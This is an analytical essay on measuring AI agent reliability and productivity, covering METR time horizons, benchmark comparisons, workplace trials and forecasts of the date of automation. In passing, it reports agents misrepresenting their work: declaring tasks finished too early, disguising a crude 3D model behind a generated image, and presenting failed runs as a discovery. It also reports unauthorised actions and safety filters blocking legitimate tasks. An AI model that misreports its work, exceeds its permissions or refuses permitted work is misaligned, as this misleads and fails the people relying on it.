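Why should success fall with length at all? The simplest explanation is that a long task contains more chances to make a fatal mistake. Suppose an agent has the same chance, q, of getting through each minute of a task without one, measuring the minutes in human working time. To finish a task of t minutes it must get through all of them, so its chance of success is q multiplied by itself t times, or q^t. By definition, the 50% horizon T is the length at which this chance is one half. So q^T = 1/2, q = 2^(−1/T), and the chance of success on a task of length t is

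2^(−t/T).

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, called T the agent's half-life because radioactive atoms decay by the same formula. Under this formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks should succeed on 81% of two-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour ones.

By the same formula, the horizon at any other success rate s is T × log₂(1/s), which is about 0.32T at 80% and T/69 at 99%. An agent with an eight-hour half-life could therefore do tasks of 2 hours 35 minutes at 80% reliability but only seven-minute tasks at 99%. To do eight-hour tasks with 99% reliability, an agent would need a half-life of 552 hours, or more than three months of full-time work.

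### Where the data depart from the half-life

The measured gap between models' 50% and 80% horizons is wider than a constant risk of failure predicts. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, while a constant risk predicts about three times. For Mythos Preview, the half-life formula and the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of 9.6 hours, well below the 16 hours at which METR thought it necessary to warn readers.

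The difference grows at higher success rates. The table compares two agents with the same 50% horizon of eight hours. One follows the half-life formula, and the other follows METR's logistic curve, with an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as its 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Half-life formula | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes |
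| 90% | 1 hour 13 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 95% | 36 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 2 minutes |

Nobody knows which column is more accurate in the bottom row, because METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would ruin the result. If the scoring program wrongly failed 1% of correct answers, even a perfect agent would barely reach 99%. METR expects the horizon at high reliability to follow a trend similar to that of the 50% horizon, but this is an extrapolation.

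One explanation for the wider gap is that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task, perhaps because an agent that has got through the start has understood the problem. Ord came to favour this view in 2026 and gave up the constant half-life. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve can't establish it, because differences between tasks produce the same pattern. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 16 hours on half of all tasks, which suit it well, and one hour on the other half, which suit it badly. Its risk of failure is constant within each task, but the long tasks it completes are mostly ones that suit it. Its overall 50% horizon is therefore about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 4.5, which is within the range that Kwa and colleagues measured.

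Running the same task several times helps separate the two explanations. If risk is constant within each task, succeeding in all four attempts at a one-hour task is as hard as completing one four-hour task. The 50% horizon for four straight successes should then be four times shorter than the ordinary one, however much the tasks differ. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found it was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter. Taken at face value, this means the risk rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

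That conclusion assumes that the first hour of a long task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption in four experiments with two open models by asking for twice as many steps and comparing accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Accuracy on those early steps was lower in the longer version every time, and the largest single cause seemed to be the longer lists in the prompt. The test used artificial problems, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real work. Still, the result is a reason to distrust any calculation that treats a long task as a series of short ones, including the half-life formula. I would treat T/69 as a rough illustration of how much harder 99% reliability is to reach than 50%.

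### What an average success rate leaves out

Benchmarks usually report the chance that an agent succeeds on one attempt. Some now also report the chance that it succeeds on every one of several attempts, which matters to a customer who asks the same question every month. An agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time has a 99.8% chance of getting it right at least once in four tries, but only a 41% chance of getting it right all four times.

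Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap* collects recent results of this kind, most of them for models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced. On a test of customer support for a bank, GPT-5.5 succeeded on about 37% of tasks in a single attempt and on about 21% in all four of four attempts. If its failures had been random, the second figure would have been about 2%, so it must have been consistently good at some tasks and consistently bad at others. On a test of tax work, GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 78% on a single attempt and 29% on all five of five. Since 0.78⁵ is also about 29%, its errors look almost perfectly random. The tax agent's average score is twice as high, but the bank agent's failures are more predictable, so the bank could find out which tasks not to give it.

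METR's data lie between these extremes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability in a 2026 paper by Rabanser and colleagues, which Arachne summarises. The list comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The other three are robustness (whether small changes in conditions cause a failure), predictability (whether the system can identify when it is likely to fail), and safety (how bad the failures are). Across two benchmarks, reliability lagged well behind accuracy, and on some measures newer models were no better than older ones. For example, agents had trouble with minor changes in how data was named or formatted.

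Predictability depends on calibration. When a well-calibrated agent says it is 90% sure, it is right about 90% of the time, so a manager can check only the answers it doubts. Ordinary accuracy scores don't measure this. On FACTS, a group of tests of factual accuracy, the best model in Arachne's survey averaged about 71%. An assistant with that score would be quite useful if it admitted ignorance on the other 29% of questions, but if it made up answers to them, a manager would have to check every answer.

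Agents have been poor at noticing what they don't know. In one benchmark, the testers removed necessary information or made the request ambiguous, and the agent had to notice the problem and ask a simulated user. Models solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had complete information. They solved 4–24% when the information was missing or ambiguous, and GPT-5.5 later reached about 29%.

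The severity of failures can matter more than their number. An agent that makes a $10 mistake on one task in a hundred costs ten cents a task in errors. One that makes a $50,000 mistake on one task in a thousand costs $50 a task, even though it fails a tenth as often. Rabanser and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 committed medium or severe violations, such as unauthorised actions or failures to protect personal data, on 6% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%. Few companies would keep an employee who committed such violations once a fortnight, though the rates for both models come from only two benchmarks.

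### Checking, retrying and review

The half-life formula assumes that every mistake is fatal, but people make mistakes all day and correct most of them. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its otherwise fatal mistakes, the risk per minute is multiplied by 1 − r and the half-life grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r). Catching 90% of mistakes makes the horizon ten times longer and catching 95% makes it twenty times longer, so a modest improvement in self-correction can double the horizon.

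Retrying works in a similar way. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, and something can reliably recognise a success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time reaches 99.2% in three attempts. But attempts are seldom independent. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so no number of retries would have taken its success rate much above two-thirds.

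In a system where a reviewer checks an agent's work, the reviewer is usually the weaker part. Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time, and the reviewer accepts all correct work but misses a quarter of the errors. Of every 100 first attempts, the reviewer accepts 80 good ones and 5 bad ones, so 94% of accepted work is correct. Sending rejected work back for another try doesn't improve this percentage, because the reviewer will miss the same share of errors again. To reach 99%, the reviewer would have to catch about 96% of errors. A second copy of the same model may not manage that if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

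Checks also miss faults they weren't designed to detect. On SusVibes, a test of programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with the coding tool Cursor wrote code that worked on 72.6% of tasks, but scored only 29% for security. A company that tested only whether the code worked would have approved a lot of unsafe code. Checking afterwards doesn't help with irreversible actions, such as paying the wrong supplier or sending a confidential file to a customer.

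Companies have mostly dealt with unreliable agents by having people supervise them closely. Arachne cites a study from February in which 68% of agents in real use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Human review works, but it takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Software that is easy to check

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that ease of checking explains much of the difference between AI's most impressive results and its everyday failures. On some software tasks, an agent can write a set of tests, run them easily and keep fixing whatever fails, so it can succeed despite making bad decisions along the way. In March 2026, Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon of public models on such tasks was already between a month and several years, if the tasks needed few new ideas. This was about 20 times as long as their horizon on METR's tasks, whereas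 he had expected it to be only about four times as long.

He based the estimate partly on his own trials. He gave agents two software projects that would take a person between 3 and 30 years, with an hour or two of written guidance, and they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result came close to a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and missing features. The agents also tended to declare the work finished too early, and their code was low quality. On a hard AI research task that required good ideas and judgment about which to try, they made between a few days' and slightly over a week's progress.

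Greenblatt's forecast of only hours or days at 90% success is hard to reconcile with the half-life formula, which puts the 90% horizon at about 15% of the 50% horizon. The forecast makes more sense if some projects contain a flaw that the agent's tests never reveal. If 15% of long projects contain such a flaw, the agent can succeed on at most 85% of them, even if it spends months correcting its other mistakes. Its 50% horizon could then be years long, but its 90% horizon would have to be shorter than these projects.

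When a task is easy to check, companies can train AI on it, and the AI can check its own work as it goes. Greenblatt thinks the second advantage is larger. Tasks can be checkable by the agent itself, checkable only by its developers, or hard for anyone to check, and he sees a bigger gap between the first two kinds than between the last two. A forecaster predicting how AI will do at an office job should therefore ask whether the agent could soon discover its own mistakes.

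### Work that depends on judgement

METR's November tests included some work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal notes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say much about how fast models are improving at them.

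OpenAI and Google have released figures on how well AI does the tasks their own staff give it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses them to calculate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Greenblatt had earlier guessed that horizons on random tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, but his guess was for 50% success.

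Naam's comparison has weaknesses. He derived the long estimates from each model's score on an index of other benchmarks, not from METR's measurements. He also responds to the objection that some of the tasks staff assign may be impossible, which could matter a great deal at the 80% success level. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Under the half-life formula, this alone would make the 80% horizon nearly four times shorter. If 20% were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon to measure. The exact multiples are therefore uncertain, but OpenAI itself says that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, so there isn't much doubt about the direction of the gap.

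### Comparing AI with fallible people

These numbers mean little without a human error rate to compare them with. METR's professionals failed some of the tasks, including a few that none of them completed. Zhao cites an analysis by Hamilton that fitted the same type of curve to human and AI success rates, and found that the human rate fell much more slowly than the AI rate as tasks got longer.

Suppose a person and an AI both succeed half the time on eight-hour tasks. Using Hamilton's fitted value for people and the middle of the fitted range for leading models, the AI would succeed about 88% of the time on a 48-minute task and the person about 74%. On a 32-hour task, the AI would succeed about 14% of the time and the person about 31%. An AI can thus be more reliable than a person on short tasks and less reliable on long ones, so whether it has reached "human reliability" depends on the length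 of the task. The comparison is rough because some of the people may have given up on a task that they could have finished.

The result also depends on which people the AI is compared with. A freelancer who has never seen the project is a fair comparison for METR's tasks but not for the office assistant's job, where the alternative is someone who has done it for two years and knows which supplier always gets the date wrong. A colleague may also approve the assistant's large payments and an accountant may review the books, so the company should compare the errors left after its usual checks with those left after the checks it would put on the agent.

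A model that makes errors as often as human workers could still do more harm than they do. A careless bookkeeper causes trouble for one company, and another bookkeeper will probably make different mistakes, but thousands of companies using the same model could all make the same mistake in the same week. An insurer or a regulator might therefore reasonably require the model to be more reliable than any single person it replaces.

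## Measuring productivity against human workers

An AI agent that makes no more mistakes than a person may still not be worth using if it is slow, expensive or needs constant checking. Researchers compare AI's productivity with people's in three main ways: they grade its output against professionals' work, try it on their own organisation's tasks, and time people working with and without it. These methods give quite different estimates of how close AI is to matching a competent worker.

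### Grading AI against professionals

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Experienced professionals based its 1,320 tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other members of the same occupation then compared the AI's version with an expert's, without knowing which was which. At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. Three months later, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho treats that score as parity with industry experts and thinks Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better.

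Because ties count as successes, an AI that was as good as the experts would score above 50% on this test. If two equally good professionals tied a fifth of the time, each would win or tie 60% of their comparisons. The percentage also doesn't show how bad the losses are. A report slightly duller than the expert's and a report with made-up figures each count as one loss, though only the second could make an employer lose a client.

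The Remote Labor Index is much harder. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, from architecture and animation to data analysis, each with a client's brief, input files and the finished work of a paid professional. Human evaluators judge whether a paying client would consider the AI's version at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on six projects (2.5%). Claude Fable 5 has since passed on 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

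The testers tried hard not to understate what the models could do, giving each agent up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent played a demanding client and sent work back until it was satisfied or the money ran out. Even so, the Center for AI Safety judged that no client would accept as finished any of the three Fable 5 deliverables it published as examples. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring, for instance, looked good at first, but closer inspection showed problems with the prongs holding the stone. GPT-5.5 did worse in an architecture project, where it used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its actual 3D model was a crude, untextured shape.

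That picture helps explain why the index still needs human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models, where it agreed with people that about 3% of projects passed. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, but a forecaster who relied on it would have seen much faster progress than clients would. To catch the fake bathroom, it would have had to open the 3D file and look around, and AI judges are bad at operating such software for the same reasons that AI workers are.

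The index also undermines the assumption behind METR's time horizon that AI is less likely to succeed at tasks that take people longer. On the index's projects, the success rate stays flat or rises slightly as human working time increases. Current models can finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Forecasters therefore can't get a time horizon for remote work in general simply by shortening the one for software.

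SemiAnalysis released GDPx on 1 November 2026. Its 206 tasks, which 14 specialist firms helped to write, cover 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance, biology and software engineering. Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 12%. By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had 16.4%. Kan and colleagues point out that safety filters lower both scores by sometimes blocking tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. They think a ranking without those fields is just as defensible. An employer would probably care more about the scores that include those fields, because it would need the blocked tasks done too.

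The two tests with "GDP" in their names sample different work. OpenAI spread its tasks across large sectors of the economy. Kan and colleagues call this a mistake because AI's impact is very uneven. Their test, GDPx, leaves out fields such as government and real estate to concentrate on those where an expensive model is most worth paying for. This makes GDPx useful for comparing the newest models but a poor guide to whether one could do the office assistant's job.

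No collection of tests covers much of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 public benchmarks that AI has not yet mastered to an official list of American occupations and their tasks. The benchmarks covered 208 of 923 occupations and 924 of 18,797 tasks (about 5%). Coverage was best in computing and mathematics, at 29 of 36 occupations, but included only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor sells expert work to AI developers and would benefit from demand for more benchmarks, but the imbalance is unsurprising because programs can grade code cheaply and nobody has found a cheap way to grade work such as physiotherapy.

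Some existing benchmarks are faulty. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) cites audits that frequently found incomplete scoring programs, test set-ups that agents could exploit, and questions that models had already seen in training. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported on Epoch AI's eight new benchmark reviews. One benchmark passed, three were flawed, and four could not be judged because too little information about them had been published.

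### Trying AI on an organisation's own work

To address the weaknesses of benchmarks, Ho accepted less rigour and tested AI on his own job. In February 2026 he picked three tasks that he or his colleagues had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an agent to do it, and judged whether he would use the result.

His first task was to rebuild a website that lets visitors experiment with an economic model of AI automation. The model has more than 40 adjustable inputs. Claude Code quickly made a working site, but the site lacked some features and many of its predictions were far from the real model's.

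For the second, Claude Opus 4.5 had to turn survey results into an article for Epoch's newsletter. The first draft left out graphs and some of the survey's questions. Ho gave it about 40 comments over two rounds, and the revision fixed some problems but introduced others. He concluded that he would rather start from scratch.

The third and dullest task was copying a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to the newsletter service Substack, which takes Ho about two hours. Claude could not copy the whole text at once, so it read the page one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT's browser agent got the main text across but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the "publish" button, and Ho feared it would send the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

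Ho also forecast when AI would succeed at each task on the first try. He put the chance of success by the end of 2026 at 10% for the website, 10% for the copying and 5% for the article. He expected the chance to reach 50% by late 2027 for the website, mid-2028 for the copying, and late 2028 or early 2029 for the article. He didn't expect to lose his job then, because he hadn't chosen its hardest parts and expected to spend his time on other tasks once AI could do these.

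Epoch's October test was larger and more formal. Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Graders used a rubric listing the points on which they would judge an employee's work. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

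Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 65%. They did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis and worst on work that required judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while the human designer had made a simple one.

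Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easy points on the rubric and missed the hard ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

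When Epoch tested newer models in November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the employee standard on any task. In analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor. In research tasks, Hong found that models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious handicap for an agent that is supposed to check its own work.

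Ordinary benchmarks barely reflected the 17-point gap between the two leaders. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of benchmark results, and *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra level with it.

The finding that no model passed any task partly reflects which tasks were included. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch drops tasks as AI masters them, the remaining ones will always be those it fails, and the number of dropped tasks will be more informative. Eleven tasks from one small research group are also a narrow sample. Still, they included interactive data tools and short research reports, which are similar to two of Ho's tasks,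 so his low odds for 2026 look about right.

### Timing people with and without AI

An AI that can't do a job alone may still make the person doing it much faster. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the work. If a report takes ten hours without AI and eight hours with it, the uplift is 1.25. Timing the same person on the same task with and without AI isn't a fair comparison, because doing the task once affects the second attempt. Researchers instead run randomised trials, in which they randomly choose the tasks where the worker may use AI, so that the two groups of tasks are similar on average.

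METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks, typically about two hours long, in open-source software projects they knew well. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), an uplift of about 0.84. Afterwards they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The slowdown result is out of date because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. But developers may still overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Those in the study thought their uplift was 1.25 when it was below 1, even after weeks of recording how long their tasks took. Perhaps working with AI feels faster because it takes less effort, or because waiting for an answer doesn't feel like work. Whatever the cause, forecasts should not rely much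 on surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Those are uplifts of about 1.22 and 1.04, but both confidence intervals included zero effect. METR considered the results unreliable and thought the true uplift was probably higher. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to join, perhaps partly because the pay was lower, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part withheld tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI.

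A trial can underestimate the uplift from AI if developers leave out the tasks it helps with. Suppose AI makes half of a developer's tasks three times faster and does nothing for the other half, and that all of them take equally long without AI. The true uplift is then 1.5, but the trial will measure an uplift of 1 if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't help with. When developers run several agents at once, it is also unclear which task an hour of their time belongs to. Finding people willing to be in the comparison group also gets harder as AI becomes more useful.

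High uplift is weak evidence that AI could do the work alone. The farm machines in Cotra's *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) give people an enormous uplift but produce nothing without them.

### Why counting code is misleading

Companies often prefer figures that don't require a trial, such as how many lines of code each engineer contributes or what share of the code AI writes. But lines of code only measure volume. A good engineer may improve a program by deleting a thousand lines, and an agent may write 300 lines to solve a problem that needed 30, leaving colleagues with more to read, test and maintain. When code takes little effort to write, people also produce code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as one-off tools and throwaway experiments. Some of it is valuable, but much less so per line than what they wrote when every line took effort.

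The share of code that AI writes has a different flaw. It can be close to 100% even when uplift is modest. An engineer might spend 30% of the week writing code and the rest on design, meetings, testing and review. If AI takes over 90% of the writing and does it ten times faster, 27 of every 100 hours shrink to 2.7 and the other 73 don't change, so the uplift is 100/75.7, or 1.32. Even if AI wrote its share instantly, the uplift would be only 1.37.

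### The arithmetic of partial automation

The engineer's example follows a general rule, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work, measured by the time it used to take, becomes s times faster, the total speed-up is

1/((1 − f) + f/s).

The first term is the unchanged work, and the second is the accelerated work. With f = 0.9 and s = 10, the speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3. If AI did its 90% instantly, the speed-up would still be only 10, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before. Raising f from 0.9 to 0.99 would then multiply the speed-up by another ten, so automating the last few per cent of a job can matter more than speeding up the rest.

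The formula assumes that nobody has to look at what the AI produces. Suppose that checking takes a fraction c of the time the automated work used to take, and that a person has to redo a fraction e of that work by hand. The speed-up becomes

1/((1 − f) + f/s + f(c + e)).

The table applies this to a job that used to take 100 hours, with f = 0.9 and s = 10.

| Checking and correction | Hours now | Speed-up |
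|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 5.3 |
| Checking takes 20% of the old time | 37 | 2.7 |
| The same, and a person redoes a fifth of the work | 55 | 1.8 |
| Checking takes 50%, and a person redoes a fifth | 82 | 1.2 |

AI slows the job down once 1/s + c + e exceeds 1. With s = 10, this happens when checking and redoing together take more than 90% of the original time, which they easily can. Ho wrote 40 comments on his article and would then have rewritten the whole thing, so e was 1 for that task and AI only added time. In METR's first trial, the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. If the rejected suggestions corresponded to 56% of the work and s were 10, AI would stop saving time once checking took 34% of the original time.

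A company may care more about hours of labour than about when the job is finished. In the table's third row, the AI accounts for nine of the 55 hours. If it works overnight, the person works only 46 hours instead of 100, which reduces labour by a factor of 2.2. The newsletter Latent Space measured GPT-6 Astra at 33 tokens (pieces of words) a second. OpenAI charges at most $50 per million tokens, so the AI costs at most about $6 an hour. At a wage of $40 an hour, the cost of the job falls from $4,000 to $1,894, of which $54 is for the AI. Running many copies in parallel costs more, but in this example almost all of the expense is human supervision and repair, so a cheaper model would hardly reduce the total.

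Failures can also be expensive when nobody repairs them, because the client still pays for the failed attempts. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each freelance project. A client who spent the full $150 every time and kept only the 15.8% of deliverables that passed would pay about $950 per usable deliverable, not counting the cost of checking them. If the client could tell in advance which projects would succeed, the cost would fall to $150.

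The formulas treat the amount of each kind of work as fixed, which tends to understate the benefit. When charts take much less time to make, a research group may make ten times as many and still work almost the same hours. Whether its productivity has risen then depends on how useful the extra charts are.

### High scores and modest economic effects

By early 2026, models had matched professionals on GDPval, but Ho described the economic effects of AI as muted. In October, Hong and colleagues still thought economic impact was growing more slowly than benchmark scores. If AI can do professional work as well as professionals, the effects should be visible in the economy by now.

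Ho thinks the main reason is that benchmarks favour clean, easily graded tasks. The results above support him. Models that do well on GDPval, where the task description supplies most of what a worker needs to know, fail most freelance projects and all of Epoch's current tasks. Models were also weak at computer use. Ho cites METR's finding that time horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures, which would reduce a five-hour horizon to between three and eight minutes.

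Hong and colleagues stress the threshold between AI work that is helpful and AI work that is finished. When the work meets 65% of the requirements, a person still has to find and fix the other 35%, and the table shows how quickly that can use up the savings. Once the AI crosses the threshold, people can stop doing the task, as Epoch has begun to do with its simplest charts.

Jobs also include much work that no one has tried to automate. Mollick notes that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many. Automating some tasks makes the remaining ones the bottleneck. In Ho's example, if Claude became better than Epoch's staff at preparing questions for their podcast, the limiting skill would be asking good follow-ups during the conversation.

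Part of the gap probably exists because most organisations have been slow to use AI that is already good enough. The average firm has far less experience with AI than a group that studies it for a living. But slow adoption can't explain Epoch's results. Epoch's staff want to use AI, know how to, and automated a task soon after a model could do it, yet they still found nothing else to hand over completely. They are held back by what the models can do, while a hospital or a bank could well be held back by both the models and slow adoption.

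The effects are probably still small. If AI could help with a fifth of all work, people used it for a quarter of that work (f = 0.05), and it doubled their speed even after time spent checking (s = 2), the economy's output per hour would rise by 2.6%. Spread over three years, that is less than 1% a year, and national productivity figures often move by more than that for unrelated reasons. AI could therefore be very useful to the people who use it and still have little visible effect on the national figures.

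These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different forecasts. If slow adoption were the only cause, better models would change little in the short run. The test results point more towards missing capability and the threshold for finished work, in which case economic effects could arrive quite suddenly. If a piece of work has ten requirements, all of which must be met, and errors are independent, an AI that meets 65% of requirements would produce finished work about 1% of the time. That figure rises to 14% for an AI that meets 82% of requirements, 60% at 95%, and 90% at 99%. An employer would therefore find little use for the AI until it met nearly all requirements, when a few more percentage points would make it much more useful.

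## Extending trends to a date

If an AI becomes useful to an employer only once it meets nearly all of a job's requirements, a forecaster needs to know roughly when it will meet them. Forecasters usually extend the trend in an indicator, most often METR's time horizon, to the level that this milestone seems to require.

### Counting doublings

In May 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. Suppose an agent needs an 80% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, before a company can let it work on a project unsupervised. Getting there from 3.1 hours takes log₂(167/3.1), or about 5.75, doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the agent arrives 23 months later, in April 2028. If each takes seven, it arrives in September 2029.

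A working year of 2,000 hours needs 9.3 doublings, which gives June 2029 at four months each and October 2031 at seven.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's data file had no newer 80% figure in October and was last updated on 8 May. METR's November tests used new tasks, on which Faisal puts the best models' time horizon at about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the usual four- to sixfold gap applies, the 80% horizon would be 7 to 10 hours. Extending the trend from 8 hours in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, moves the earliest of these dates only from April to March 2028, because the horizon had grown at roughly the projected rate since the earlier figure.

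The number of doublings needed depends on the logarithm of the required horizon, so even a large error in that horizon changes the forecast date fairly little. A forecaster who sets the horizon ten times too low is off by 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the fast rate. An error in the doubling time matters more for distant milestones, because it affects every doubling along the way.

### From seven months to four

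METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* recalculated the trend with more tasks, and the estimated doubling time depended heavily on which models it included.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
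| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The commonly cited doubling time of "seven months" is about six and a half months, and "four months" is an estimate of 131 days, rounded down. The 95% confidence interval for the 131-day estimate is 107 to 161 days. That uncertainty alone puts the projected date for a one-month horizon anywhere from January to November 2028.

The main change between the two columns was to the tasks. On the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models and reused the old results for the period before 2023, which is why the first row barely changes. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

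Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already seen a milder acceleration in the old data. He put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which made progress in 2025 about 50% faster than its historical rate. He had thought there were decent arguments for an eight-hour 50% horizon by that August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes.

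Recent points on the chart are also the least certain. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut delays a forecast by only five or six weeks. But the correction also flattens the trend slightly, which can cause a longer delay over nine doublings.

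One informal test favours the faster rate. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours. Doubling every seven months would raise that to 18 hours by the end of 2026, while doubling every four months would raise it to about 48. Before Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40. Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours within two and a half months of Opus 4.5's release, and by autumn METR's results were near a working week. The new tasks make the comparison imperfect, but these results were well above what the seven-month trend predicted.

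### Growth faster than exponential

A constant doubling time means exponential growth. Some forecasters expect growth to be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes D months and each later one takes 10% less. Then n doublings take

10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As n rises, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so the total never exceeds 10D. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon passes every finite length within 40 months. The table applies this to the starting point of 3.1 hours in May 2026 and includes the opposite case, in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before.

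| Required 80% horizon | Constant 7 months | Constant 4 months | 4 months, speeding up | 4 months, slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | September 2029 | April 2028 | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| One working year | October 2031 | June 2029 | June 2028 | February 2031 |
| Ten working years | September 2033 | July 2030 | October 2028 | February 2034 |

The three four-month columns differ by less than a year for a one-month horizon, but by more than five years for a ten-year horizon. Whether growth is accelerating therefore matters most to people who think the milestone requires a very long horizon.

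There are a few reasons to expect horizon growth to accelerate. The measured doubling time has already fallen. For people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks, since anyone who can plan and correct a month's work can probably keep going. Steady improvement in self-correction would also shorten the doubling time. If an agent caught 90% of its otherwise fatal mistakes, and that share rose by one percentage point a month, its horizon would first double in five months and then double again in two and a half. And an AI that could handle projects of any length would have an infinite horizon, which constant doubling never reaches.

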